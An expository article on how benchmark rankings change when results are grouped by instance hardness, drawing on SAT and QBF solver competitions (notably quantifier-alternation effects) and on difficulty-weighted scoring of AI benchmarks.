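# Grouping AI benchmark results by hardness, and what SAT and QBF solver rankings show about reversals

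## Solvers, benchmarks and the problem with a single average

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases on which researchers compare programs. Each test case, called an instance, is a formula if the program is a solver for logical formulas, or a question or task if it is an AI model. Researchers usually give each program one number, such as the share of instances it got right, and rank the programs by that number. Researchers who compare solvers have found that the ranking can change when they group the instances by some measurable property and rank the solvers within each group. AI benchmarks also mix easy and hard instances and report an average, so their rankings could change in the same way. The solver case is older and simpler, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

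### SAT and what a solver does

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to its variables makes a Boolean formula true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. A very small example is

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

The first clause needs at least one of x and y to be true, and the second needs at least one of them to be false. Setting x to true and y to false satisfies both. If we add the clauses (x ∨ ¬y) and (¬x ∨ y), each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible. Faster methods are useful because planning, scheduling and the verification of hardware and software can all be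 written as SAT problems, as Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) point out in *SATzilla*.

A SAT solver takes such a formula and looks for an answer. The *Output Format* page of the SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, permits three answers: "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" and "unknown". A solver that answers "satisfiable" also prints the assignment it found. In the main track, a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must write out a proof, which a separate program checks. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong answer or a wrong certificate disqualifies the solver, so every result from a solver that stays in the ranking is either right or missing.

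A missing result usually means that time or memory ran out. The SAT Competition's main track allows 5,000 seconds per formula, according to the competition's *Competition Tracks* page. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account of that summer's logic conferences by the research group SAtRes, reports that the 2026 winner solved 276 formulas within that limit. "Solved" therefore means solved within some limit, and a solver might have solved a formula it missed if it had run for another hour. To reward speed as well as coverage, the organisers rank solvers by PAR-2, the average running time over all formulas, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit.

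### Quantifiers and the polynomial hierarchy

In a quantified Boolean formula, or QBF, every variable stands under a "for all" (∀) or a "there exists" (∃). Putting quantifiers in front of the two-clause formula above gives

∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y).

This formula is true because giving y the opposite value of x satisfies both clauses. With the quantifiers in the other order, ∃y ∀x, it is false, because no single value of y works for both values of x. A variable can depend only on the variables to its left, and much of the difficulty of QBF comes from this restriction.

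A quantifier block is a run of variables under the same quantifier. The prefix ∃x ∃y ∀z has two blocks, {x, y} and {z}. A formula with n blocks has n−1 alternations. An ordinary SAT problem has one "there exists" block and no alternations.

The number of alternations in a QBF determines its level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of problems. The first level includes NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. SAT belongs to NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate. Lonsing and Egly (2018) state in *Evaluating QBF Solvers* that deciding a QBF with k alternations is complete for the corresponding class at level k+1, which means that every problem in that class can be translated into it. With no limit on alternations, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve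 with a polynomial amount of memory.

These statements describe the worst case, so a solver may finish a particular formula with twenty alternations in a fraction of a second, and every solver in a contest may fail on one with no alternations. Still, alternations are easy to count before running a solver, and when Lonsing and Egly sorted competition formulas by that count, the solver rankings changed from group to group.

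### Choosing among solvers

If different solvers suit different formulas, somebody has to decide which one to run. The mathematician John Rice gave this decision its general form in a Purdue University report, Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, which became a journal article in 1976. The formulation has a set of instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each instance. The task is to find a rule that assigns an algorithm to every instance so that overall performance is as good as possible. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*, write it as a search for the mapping s that optimises

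E[m(i, s(i))],

where i is an instance drawn from some distribution, s(i) is the algorithm chosen for it, and m is the performance measure. In practice the rule cannot see how hard i will prove to be, so it works from features: quantities such as the number of variables or clauses. Computing features takes time, and that time counts against the rule.

An easy way to choose a solver is to run every candidate on a representative set of formulas and use only the one with the best average. Xu and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" and complain that it led people to neglect solvers that were poor on average but excellent on particular formulas. Their program, SATzilla, picks a solver for each formula instead.

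A portfolio is the set of solvers to choose from, and a selector is a program that chooses one for each instance. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, would reserve "portfolio" for solvers that all run in parallel on the same instance. The single best solver is the portfolio member with the best average over all instances. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the best member for each instance. It cannot exist as a program, because it would have to know the results in advance, but anyone with a full table of results can compute its score. The gap between the scores of the single best solver and the virtual best solver is the headroom, the most that choosing per instance could gain.

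An invented table shows how these fit together. It lists the running times, in seconds, of three solvers on six formulas. A dash means the solver did not finish the formula within the 100-second limit.

| Formula | Quantifier blocks | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 40 | – | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | – | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | – | – | 30 |
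| 5 | 9 | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| 6 | 9 | – | – | 70 | 70 |
| Solved | | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| PAR-2 | | 77.5 | 125 | 140 | 30.8 |

Solver A is the single best solver by either measure. The virtual best solver finishes all six formulas, two more than Solver A, and its PAR-2 score is about 47 seconds lower.

When the formulas are sorted by number of blocks, A solves all four with two or three blocks, and B solves half of them. On the two formulas with nine blocks, A solves neither and B again solves half. This looks like a ranking reversal, in which A beats B in one group and B beats A in another, but with only two formulas in a group it could easily be luck. If these rates held on many more formulas, and nine-block formulas made up a share h of the benchmark, A's overall score would be 1−h and B's would be ½ for any h. A would lead when h is below one half and trail when it is above. The overall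 ranking can therefore change with the mix of formulas the organisers happen to collect, even if the solvers stay the same.

Sorting by number of blocks recovers only half of the headroom, however. A selector that looks only at the block count could send formulas 1 to 4 to A and the other two to B, and solve five of the six. Formula 6 needs C, but the block count doesn't distinguish it from formula 5, which is in the same group.

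Choosing a solver for each formula could also improve results in real contests. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, Bischl and colleagues report, the best of 35 solvers finished 77% of 300 formulas, while a perfect choice for each formula would have finished 92%. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB first in the main track, with 327 of 400 formulas solved, 173 of them satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable. CaDiCaL-SC2025 came first on unsatisfiable formulas, solving 161, but was not among the top three overall. The margin of seven formulas is small, and the totals alone cannot rule out chance. Results can be grouped by satisfiability after the contest, but a selector would have to guess it, since determining whether a formula is satisfiable is the solver's task.

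### What an AI benchmark score averages

The score of an AI model on a benchmark is the same kind of number. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, and the headline figure is the average accuracy across all of them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score of a model on n questions as

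S = (1/n) · [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)],

where zᵢ is the difficulty of question i on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(z) is the model's expected success at difficulty z. Plotted against z, s is the model's success curve. The curve belongs to the model and the list of difficulties belongs to the benchmark, and the score blends the two. The gap between two models is likewise an average of the gap between their curves, in which each stretch of the scale counts in proportion to the number of questions that fall there.

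Sun and colleagues estimated these difficulties for 25 benchmarks with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. They then measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread of difficulty. In 10 of the 25, questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the difficulty scale, on average, to become evenly spread. An even spread is a sensible default for someone with no particular use in mind, but a company whose customers mostly ask easy questions may well want a benchmark with mostly easy questions. An uneven spread becomes a problem when readers take the resulting ranking as neutral.

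AI scores also average over a kind of variation that the solver table leaves out, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their results varied more from question to question. When judging whether arguments are logically valid, they more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. We would therefore learn more from sorting the questions by difficulty on the first task than on the second.

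NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that population. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the first measure but not the second.

Sorting questions by hardness also requires the result on every question, and those results are unavailable for many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, works from averages for this reason.

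### Capability and safety evaluations

Everything so far assumes that success is good and that more ability brings more of it. That fits a capability evaluation, which measures what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Safety evaluations often test instead how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request or flatters its user. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a tendency a propensity, as distinct from a capability. The two kinds of evaluation overlap, since some safety evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, where a high score is bad.

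The distinction matters for sorting because "hard" may have no single meaning for a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the last, so both fail. In a standard capability model, the probability of success rises steadily with ability. The paper replaces that curve with a hill-shaped one, in which success is likely only when the model's propensity falls within a range specific to the instance.

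Two instances can have different bands. If one leaves more room for caution and the other for boldness, the first will be easier for a cautious model and the second for a bold one, so no single ordering from easy to hard is right for both models. Safety evaluations of this kind could produce reversals even with perfect measurement and unlimited data.

Each group in a sorted benchmark holds fewer instances than the whole, so chance has a larger effect on its results. Sorting also helps only if the chosen property is related to where the programs differ. The questions for both solvers and AI models are therefore when a single average misleads and whether sorting by hardness corrects it.

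## How QBF solver rankings change with quantifier alternations

Lonsing and Egly tested whether quantifier alternations affect solver rankings by grouping the formulas of a 2017 contest by number of quantifier blocks and ranking 11 solvers within each group. The block count is a structural parameter, meaning that anyone can compute it from a formula before running a solver. In one version of the experiment, a different solver came first in each of the five groups. How solvers handle "for all" explains much of this variation. The two methods that have shaped the field most are expansion and clause-learning search.

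### Two ways to handle "for all"

Expansion removes a "for all" variable by writing out both of its cases. In the small formula from earlier, ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), y may depend on x, so each case gets its own copy, y₀ for x false and y₁ for x true. The clauses shrink to (y₀) in the first case and (¬y₁) in the second. An ordinary SAT solver can satisfy both, so the formula is true. In the other order, ∃y ∀x, y cannot depend on x, so the two cases share a single y. The clauses become (y) and (¬y), which contradict each other, so the formula is false.

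Writing out every case of u universal variables can produce 2ᵘ copies of the formula. Solvers such as RAReQS therefore start with a few cases and add another only when it refutes the current candidate solution. When a formula has many quantifier blocks, RAReQS has to apply this procedure recursively.

A clause-learning solver assigns variables one at a time, broadly from left to right along the quantifier prefix, and backs up when a clause fails. It then works out which assignments caused the failure and adds a clause that rules out that combination. It keeps similar records of the branches in which every clause holds.

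The new clauses come from the rules of Q-resolution. One rule merges a clause containing y with a clause containing ¬y and removes y and ¬y. Another drops a "for all" variable from a clause if every "there exists" variable in that clause is quantified to its left. For ∃y ∀x (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), the second rule drops x from both clauses and leaves (y) and (¬y). Merging those gives an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so the formula is false. If the formula begins with ∀x ∃y instead, y is to the right of x, so the second rule does not apply and the refutation correctly fails, since the formula is now true.

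### The experiment

Lonsing and Egly started from the 523 formulas of QBFEVAL'17, the 2017 edition of a regular QBF contest. Of these, 326 (62%) had two or three quantifier blocks, and only 85 had more than 20. The imbalance arises because the people who write QBFs mostly have problems that need few alternations. In a snapshot of QBFLIB, the field's public library, about 70% of 16,748 formulas had at most three blocks.

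They call this imbalance alternation bias, and they worry that it affects future research as well as one year's medals. If a contest contains mostly formulas with few quantifier blocks, a new method that excels on formulas with many blocks will look mediocre, and researchers may stop working on it.

The 11 solvers were top-ranked entrants in the contest, and they used six methods:

| Method | Solvers |
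|---|---|
| Expansion | RAReQS, Rev-Qfun, Ijtihad, DynQBF |
| Clause-learning search | DepQBF, Qute |
| An older style of backtracking search, with learning added | GhostQ |
| Splitting the formula into a sequence of SAT problems | CAQE, QESTO |
| One SAT solver per block, nested | QSTS |
| A hybrid that passes clauses learned by DepQBF to Ijtihad | Heretic |

Each solver had 1,800 seconds of processor time and seven gigabytes of memory per formula.

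Preprocessors, which simplify a formula before a solver starts, complicate the comparison because they help some solvers and hurt others. Lonsing and Egly used two, Bloqqer and HQSpre. For each one, they discarded every formula that it solved outright or reduced to plain SAT, which left 437 formulas with Bloqqer and 312 with HQSpre. They then ran the solvers on the original and simplified versions of each set.

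### Results by number of blocks

Rev-Qfun solved 174 of the 437 original formulas, the most of any solver. GhostQ followed with 145, and RAReQS and CAQE tied at 126. The next table gives the counts for the five solvers that came first in at least one group, with the best count in bold. The last column, for the virtual best solver, counts the formulas that at least one of the 11 solvers solved.

| Blocks | Formulas | GhostQ | Rev-Qfun | Heretic | DepQBF | CAQE | Virtual best |
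|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | **32** | 17 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 215 | 89 | **101** | 50 | 47 | 56 | 133 |
| 4–10 | 63 | 4 | 25 | **34** | 14 | 25 | 51 |
| 11–20 | 36 | 3 | 6 | 11 | **20** | 10 | 23 |
| 21 or more | 60 | 17 | 25 | 25 | 28 | **30** | 40 |
| All | 437 | 145 | **174** | 122 | 115 | 126 | 288 |

GhostQ and Heretic show the sharpest contrast. On formulas with two or three quantifier blocks, GhostQ solved 44% and Heretic 19%. On formulas with four or more, GhostQ solved 15% and Heretic 44%. GhostQ ranks higher overall, with 23 more formulas solved, because 278 of the 437 formulas have two or three blocks.

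Some of the group wins are much narrower. At 4–10 blocks, Heretic solved 34 formulas and RAReQS solved 33, and at 21 or more blocks, CAQE solved two more than DepQBF. Which solver won these groups means little without a test of whether chance could explain the gaps.

Expansion can also work well on formulas with 4–10 quantifier blocks, not just on those with fewer. Ijtihad, the expansion half of Heretic, solved 32 formulas in this group by itself, while DepQBF solved 14. Clause learning has a clear lead only at 11–20 blocks, where DepQBF solved 20 formulas and no expansion solver solved more than six.

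After preprocessing, DynQBF was the most extreme example of a solver with a strength that doesn't show in the overall ranking. On the formulas simplified by Bloqqer, it came last of the 11 solvers, with 65 solved. But it came first in the two-block group, where it solved 24 of 65 formulas. RAReQS, the overall leader, solved 16 in that group. DynQBF also solved 25 formulas that no other solver did, the most of any solver. On the formulas simplified by HQSpre, it again came last overall and first in the two-block group.

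GhostQ, by contrast, solved 32 two-block formulas in their original form but only three after Bloqqer simplified them, although the size of the group had hardly changed, from 63 formulas to 65. GhostQ tries to recover the circuit from which a formula was written, and simplification may destroy the traces it needs. Someone who knew only that a formula had two blocks could not have told whether GhostQ was the best choice or close to the worst.

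Individual solvers also differ in their heuristics, the rules of thumb that steer a search, so a win for one solver is weak evidence about its method. To reduce the effect of these differences, Lonsing and Egly counted, for each method, the formulas that at least one of its solvers finished. On the 437 original formulas, expansion beat clause-learning search by 147 to 73 on those with two or three blocks and by a smaller margin, 81 to 64, on those with four or more. On the 312 original formulas, expansion led 113 to 48 with two or three blocks, but clause-learning search led 35 to 32 with four or more.

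This count favours expansion because the study included four expansion solvers and only two clause-learning solvers, so expansion had more chances to solve each formula. Clause learning still came first at 11–20 blocks in all four versions of the experiment, though in one version it led by a single formula. The four versions share most of their formulas, so these results are far from independent.

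### Why a reversal was to be expected

Theorists had reason to expect neither method to dominate. A proof system is a fixed set of rules for deriving new formulas from given ones. When a clause-learning solver reports that a formula is false, its run amounts to a proof in Q-resolution or a closely related system. An expansion solver's run amounts to a proof in the system ∀Exp+Res, which writes out cases of the universal variables and then merges clauses. If even the shortest proof that a formula is false is extremely long in one system, a solver confined to that system cannot finish quickly, however good its heuristics.

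Lonsing and Egly call two proof systems orthogonal if each has some family of formulas on which its shortest proofs grow polynomially with formula size while the other's grow exponentially. Expansion and Q-resolution are orthogonal, and so are expansion and the system behind CAQE.

*Short Proofs in QBF Expansion*, by Beyersdorff, Chew and colleagues, works through a family of formulas that favours expansion. Each formula has the prefix ∃x₁…xₙ ∀z ∃t₀…tₙ and states that some string of bits x₁…xₙ has a parity (whether it has an odd number of ones) that differs from every value of z. This is false because z can equal the parity of any string. The variable tᵢ stores the parity of the first i bits, and the clauses require tₙ to differ from z.

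Expansion has only one universal variable, z, to write out, so it makes two copies of each t, one for each value of z. Both copies start at zero and follow the same bits, so a proof can show step by step that they agree up to tₙ. This contradicts the clauses, which require tₙ to be 1 when z is 0 and 0 when z is 1. The number of steps in this proof grows polynomially with n, while every Q-resolution proof that the formula is false has exponential length.

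Other families favour Q-resolution just as strongly, but in the one that Beyersdorff and colleagues cite, the number of quantifier blocks grows without limit. They also proved that Q-resolution can have an exponential advantage only when the number of blocks keeps growing. For any fixed number of blocks, an efficient procedure turns a Q-resolution proof into an expansion proof that is at most polynomially longer, though the procedure becomes more complicated with each extra block. They offer this result as a partial explanation of what Lonsing and Egly observed.

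The theorems only partly explain the rankings of solvers in a contest. They concern false formulas, and 68 of the 174 formulas that Rev-Qfun solved were true. They show that a short proof exists, but a solver still has to find it. A proof that is only polynomially longer may still take more than 1,800 seconds, and solvers also use techniques beyond the basic proof system. GhostQ, whose search is based on Q-resolution, beat all four expansion solvers at two blocks, contrary to what the theory suggests. Lonsing and Egly say that their counts do not establish that the proof systems themselves respond differently to alternations.

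A later contest came close to isolating the effect of a proof system. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) lists two configurations of the clause-learning solver MiniQU that differ only in whether they use long-distance Q-resolution. *Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Beyersdorff, Janota and colleagues, 2021) describes this proof system as stronger than ordinary Q-resolution. On a family of artificial formulas from proof theory, designed to expose the difference, MiniQU succeeded with long-distance Q-resolution and solved hardly any formulas without it. The stronger system brought no visible benefit on the contest's 377 main-track formulas, which come mostly from applications. MiniQU solved 38 of them with it and 45 without it.

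### More blocks did not mean fewer formulas solved

Although alternations raise the worst-case complexity of QBF, the virtual best solver solved about the same or a larger share of formulas when they had more quantifier blocks. In the 312 original formulas, it solved 135 of the 215 with two or three blocks (63%) and 58 of the 97 with more (60%). In the 437 original formulas, the share rose from 63% to 72%. In the two preprocessed sets, it stayed level or rose. Rev-Qfun solved some formulas with more than 1,000 blocks.

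Selection probably accounts for part of this. The organisers of QBFEVAL'17 used earlier contest results to choose formulas, partly to get a suitable level of difficulty, and this tends to even out difficulty across the groups. Solvers might well fail more often on formulas with more blocks if the formulas were generated at random or taken straight from applications.

The same selection makes the differences between solvers more striking. While the share of formulas solved by at least one solver stayed about level, GhostQ's share fell by almost two thirds and Heretic's more than doubled. The block count affected which kind of solver did well much more than it affected how hard the formulas were overall. As a result, choosing the right solver for each formula could greatly increase the number solved. On the 437 original formulas, the virtual best solver solved 288, compared with 174 for Rev-Qfun.

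Peyrer and Pulina (2026), in *The QBF Gallery 2026*, also found no strong correlation between alternations and hardness when they evaluated solvers on 306 newer formulas in the standard clause format. One family, which compares configurations of products such as the Linux kernel, has a single alternation, and 9 of its 16 formulas remained unsolved in the organisers' trial runs. Another family, about winning strategies in games, has between 10 and 72 alternations, and only 9 of its 68 formulas remained unsolved. The first family's formulas are far larger, averaging more than 600,000 clauses, but size did not correlate strongly with hardness across the whole collection either.

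The two families also show why differences between the "few blocks" and "many blocks" groups may not be due to the number of blocks itself. Alternating quantifiers are a natural way to encode a two-player game, since every turn adds a block ("there exists a move for me such that for all your replies"). Formulas with many blocks therefore come disproportionately from games, and a solver that does well on them may do so because of some other feature of game formulas. Lonsing and Egly similarly warn that a few problems may dominate a group and that one problem can have several encodings with different numbers of alternations, but the formula files often lack the information needed to check. They also trust their two broad groups, up to three blocks and four or more, more than the small ones, some of which hold only 26 or 30 formulas.

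### What later contests add

The two later contests did not rank solvers by number of blocks, so they are only indirect evidence about the pattern. Both gave solvers 900 seconds, half the time that Lonsing and Egly allowed, and CAQE with a preprocessor won the standard track in both. CAQE is not an expansion solver, unlike the solver that led on the 437 formulas from 2017.

RAReQS, which uses expansion, and DepQBF, which uses clause learning, took part in all three evaluations. The table shows how many formulas each solved after Bloqqer had simplified them. For the two later evaluations, the DepQBF results are for its standard configuration.

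| Evaluation | Formulas | RAReQS | DepQBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonsing and Egly, 2017 formulas | 437 | 175 | 102 |
| QBF Gallery 2023 | 356 | 159 | 139 |
| QBF Gallery 2026 | 306 | 100 | 159 |

The 2026 counts include 34 formulas that Bloqqer solved on its own, which raises both solvers' counts equally. The order of the two solvers reversed between 2017 and 2026, and the share of formulas with many blocks rose. In 2017, 38% of the contest formulas had four or more blocks. In 2026, at least 47% had seven or more before preprocessing, judging by the ranges that Peyrer and Pulina give for each family. This fits the idea that formulas with many blocks favour DepQBF over RAReQS. However, the collections differ in many other ways, and the shorter time limit may also have hurt one solver more than the other.

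A better test would shorten the quantifier prefix and leave the rest of each formula alone. The preprocessor track of the 2023 contest came some way towards this. On average, Bloqqer and HQSpre cut the prefix from about 22 blocks to between seven and eight, while a third preprocessor, QRATPre+, left it at 21. (The contest report labels these figures as alternations, but the 2026 report lists one fewer for several of the same families, so they are probably blocks.) QRATPre+ nevertheless removed more clauses than either of the others. Heisinger and colleagues report these counts of solved formulas:

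| Solver | Method | No preprocessing | QRATPre+ | Bloqqer | HQSpre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAReQS | Expansion | 58 | 72 | 159 | 168 |
| DepQBF | Clause learning | 98 | 107 | 139 | 129 |
| MiniQU | Clause learning | 45 | 60 | 119 | 148 |

The first two rows support the pattern. RAReQS trailed DepQBF when the prefix was long and led it when the prefix was short, and removing clauses without removing blocks helped RAReQS little. The third row fits the pattern less well. MiniQU uses clause learning, but with HQSpre it gained 103 formulas, nearly as many as the 110 that RAReQS gained. Either short prefixes help some clause-learning solvers as much as expansion solvers, or the gains come from something else that Bloqqer and HQSpre do, such as removing more variables than QRATPre+ did.

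DynQBF continued to rank low while solving formulas that no other solver did. In 2023 it solved 70 of 377 formulas, against 231 for the winner, but no other solver solved 16 of those 70, the highest such count in the track. In 2026 it came last in the standard track, with 25 solved, and first on a separate set of artificial families from proof theory. Its counts need some caution, because a second 2023 run with the same settings solved only 59. RAReQS solved 65 in both runs, so which of the two ranked higher depended on which run the organisers counted.

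*An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming* (2025) gives this pattern as its reason for building an expansion solver for a related problem, in which variables range over integers and every existing solver relied on search. In *Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selection for Circuit QBFs*, Hoos, Peitl and colleagues (2018) found that the number of quantifier blocks was one of the three most useful features for choosing a solver automatically, along with average block size and circuit depth.

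## What counts as a measure of hardness

The number of quantifier blocks distinguished QBF solvers well but was a poor guide to difficulty, since the share of formulas that at least one solver finished hardly changed with it. Other measures track difficulty well but do little to distinguish the solvers or models being compared. Whether sorting results by hardness reveals any reversals in the rankings therefore depends on the measure used.

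Researchers use five kinds of hardness measure:

- structural parameters, which a program computes from the instance alone
- predicted running time, which a statistical model estimates for a particular solver
- human effort, such as the time a person needs
- expert labels, such as the number of reasoning steps
- difficulty inferred from the results of many models

A newer method, annotated demand scales, has a language model rate each question on several scales.

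We can compare these measures on four properties. The first is whether we can compute the measure before anyone tries the instance, which anyone choosing a solver for a new formula needs. The second is whether it is independent of the contestants, since a measure built from their results can shift when new ones join. The third is whether every contestant does worse as the measure rises, and the fourth is whether it separates contestants that work differently. If every contestant gets worse at the same rate, the measure is a good guide to difficulty, but the ranking will be the same in every group.

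### The clause-to-variable ratio in random 3-SAT

The best-known structural parameter in SAT is the clause-to-variable ratio, and it works best on random 3-SAT. In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause has three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Formulas with few or many clauses per variable are easy for solvers, and the hard ones lie in between. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows this pattern for MiniSat, a clause-learning solver, on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of times MiniSat guessed a variable's value was highest near a ratio of 4.26.

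Near the same ratio, random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A rough calculation shows why there is a switch at all. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and ratio α has on average

[2 · (7/8)^α]ⁿ

satisfying assignments. The quantity in brackets falls below 1 at a ratio of about 5.19, and beyond that point almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The real threshold is lower, at about 4.262 according to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), because a minority of formulas with a great many solutions keeps the average up.

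*Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) explains the peak in difficulty as the result of averaging over satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. As the ratio of clauses to variables rises, satisfiable formulas get harder because they have fewer solutions, while unsatisfiable formulas get easier because extra clauses make a contradiction quicker to reach. The share of unsatisfiable formulas also grows, so the average difficulty rises and then falls. If this is right, the pattern should disappear when every formula is satisfiable and has the same number of solutions, as it does in *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, a study of random formulas with exactly one solution.

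The ratio of clauses to variables works on random 3-SAT because, once we fix the number of variables, the number of clauses is the only setting left. Even so, it predicts average hardness much better than the hardness of a single formula. *Generating Difficult SAT Instances by Preventing Triangles* (2019) notes that hardness varies considerably among formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses. Near the hardness peak, a few formulas are extremely hard for backtracking solvers and many are much easier.

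Some of this variation may come from properties that no solver could compute in advance. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* reports tests on formulas that were each built around a hidden solution. The formulas varied in their mix of clause types, meaning how many clauses have one, two or three true literals under that solution. For some mixes, WalkSAT, a local-search solver that starts from a random assignment and changes one variable at a time, solved none of 100 formulas in 100 attempts at each. Whoever hides the solution knows the mix, but a solver would have to find the solution first to compute it.

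The hardest ratio can also depend on the algorithm. *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation* (2011) cites two algorithms that count all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. One was slowest at a ratio of 1.2 and the other at 1.5. Between those two values, raising the ratio makes formulas easier for one algorithm and harder for the other, so ranking formulas by ratio cannot match their order of difficulty for both.

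### Industrial formulas and treewidth

Industrial formulas come mostly from testing and verifying hardware and software. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that solvers easily handle some with tens of millions of variables. They add that the ratio of clauses to variables alone cannot explain why, because easy and hard formulas can have the same ratio. The satisfiability threshold is also poorly defined for industrial formulas, since they are not randomly generated.

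A hypothetical random formula with 300 variables and 1,278 clauses has a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.26. Adding 10,000 new variables, each with a one-literal clause that fixes its value, lowers the ratio to about 1.1 but leaves the formula as hard as before. Industrial formulas also combine parts of very different difficulty, and the overall ratio doesn't show which part will take most of the solving time.

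Treewidth is a structural parameter that depends on how a formula's variables are connected. Picture a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. The graph can be covered with overlapping sets of variables, arranged in a tree so that every line falls inside some set and the sets containing any one variable form a connected piece of the tree. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest set across all such arrangements, minus one. A chain of variables, each linked only to the next, has treewidth 1, and n variables all linked to each other have treewidth n−1.

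When the treewidth w is small, an algorithm can work through the tree one set at a time and record which assignments to that set can still be part of a solution. The number of assignments to record grows roughly as 2ʷ, but the number of sets grows only in proportion to the formula's size. Low treewidth therefore guarantees that a formula is easy for this algorithm, even if it has many variables.

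High treewidth guarantees much less, because clause-learning solvers do not use that algorithm. Industrial formulas often have large treewidth, according to *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026), yet clause-learning solvers are efficient on many of them. Li and colleagues also report that treewidth alone correlates poorly with solving time. Treewidth could separate a solver that works along the tree from one that learns clauses, but it is little help in comparing clause-learning solvers with each other.

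Researchers then turned to finer structure. Engineers build systems from modules, so the variables in the resulting formulas tend to form communities, with many links inside each community and few between them. Modularity is the usual score for this structure. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) cites earlier work that found a moderate correlation between modularity and running time. High modularity does not guarantee fast solving, however. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard even for formulas with good community structure.

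Li and colleagues looked for communities within communities and computed 49 features, including the sizes of the smallest communities and the number of links between communities, to predict the running time of the solver MapleSAT. The predictions accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of running time. That figure excludes formulas that MapleSAT solved almost at once or could not solve in 5,000 seconds. For formulas from cryptography, the share was only 48%. The clause-to-variable ratio was among the five most useful features, so it does help predict running time on industrial formulas when combined with other features.

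They also generated formulas so they could change one feature at a time. Enlarging the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about five seconds to more than 5,000. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation across collected formulas, although the generated formulas are much more regular than industrial ones. The experiments used a single solver, so they cannot show whether community structure would change a ranking.

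### Predicted running time

A statistical model can combine many features into one number, the predicted running time. SATzilla, the program by Xu and colleagues that picks a solver for each formula, rests on such predictions. They first ran every solver on a set of training formulas. For each solver, they then fitted a list of weights w so that

log(running time) ≈ w · φ(x),

where x is the formula's list of features and φ(x) contains the most useful features and products of pairs of features. They used the logarithm because running times on hard problems vary so widely. To predict the time for a new formula, SATzilla computes the features and applies the weights, which takes far less time than solving a hard formula.

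Li and colleagues count 138 features in SATzilla. Some are probes, for which a solver runs briefly on the formula and SATzilla records its progress. A measure that uses probes is not purely structural, because it depends partly on how a solver progresses on the instance.

Predictions of running time use different weights for each solver, so the same formula can have a short predicted time for one solver and a long one for another. This is useful for choosing a solver but awkward for reporting results by group, because each solver has its own ordering of the formulas. Averaging the predictions would give a single ordering but hide the differences between solvers. The predictions also depend on the training formulas and may be poor on new types of formula.

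### Human effort and expert labels

AI benchmark tasks seldom have an obvious structural parameter, so evaluators often use human performance to measure hardness. One measure is the time a person takes to finish a task, which the evaluation organisation METR uses for AI agents. Another is first-solve time, which is how long it takes the first team in a contest to solve a problem. Both can be known before any AI model tries the task, and neither depends on which models are compared. But both depend on the people involved, and first-solve time, for instance, tends to be shorter when more teams enter or when teams happen to start with that problem.

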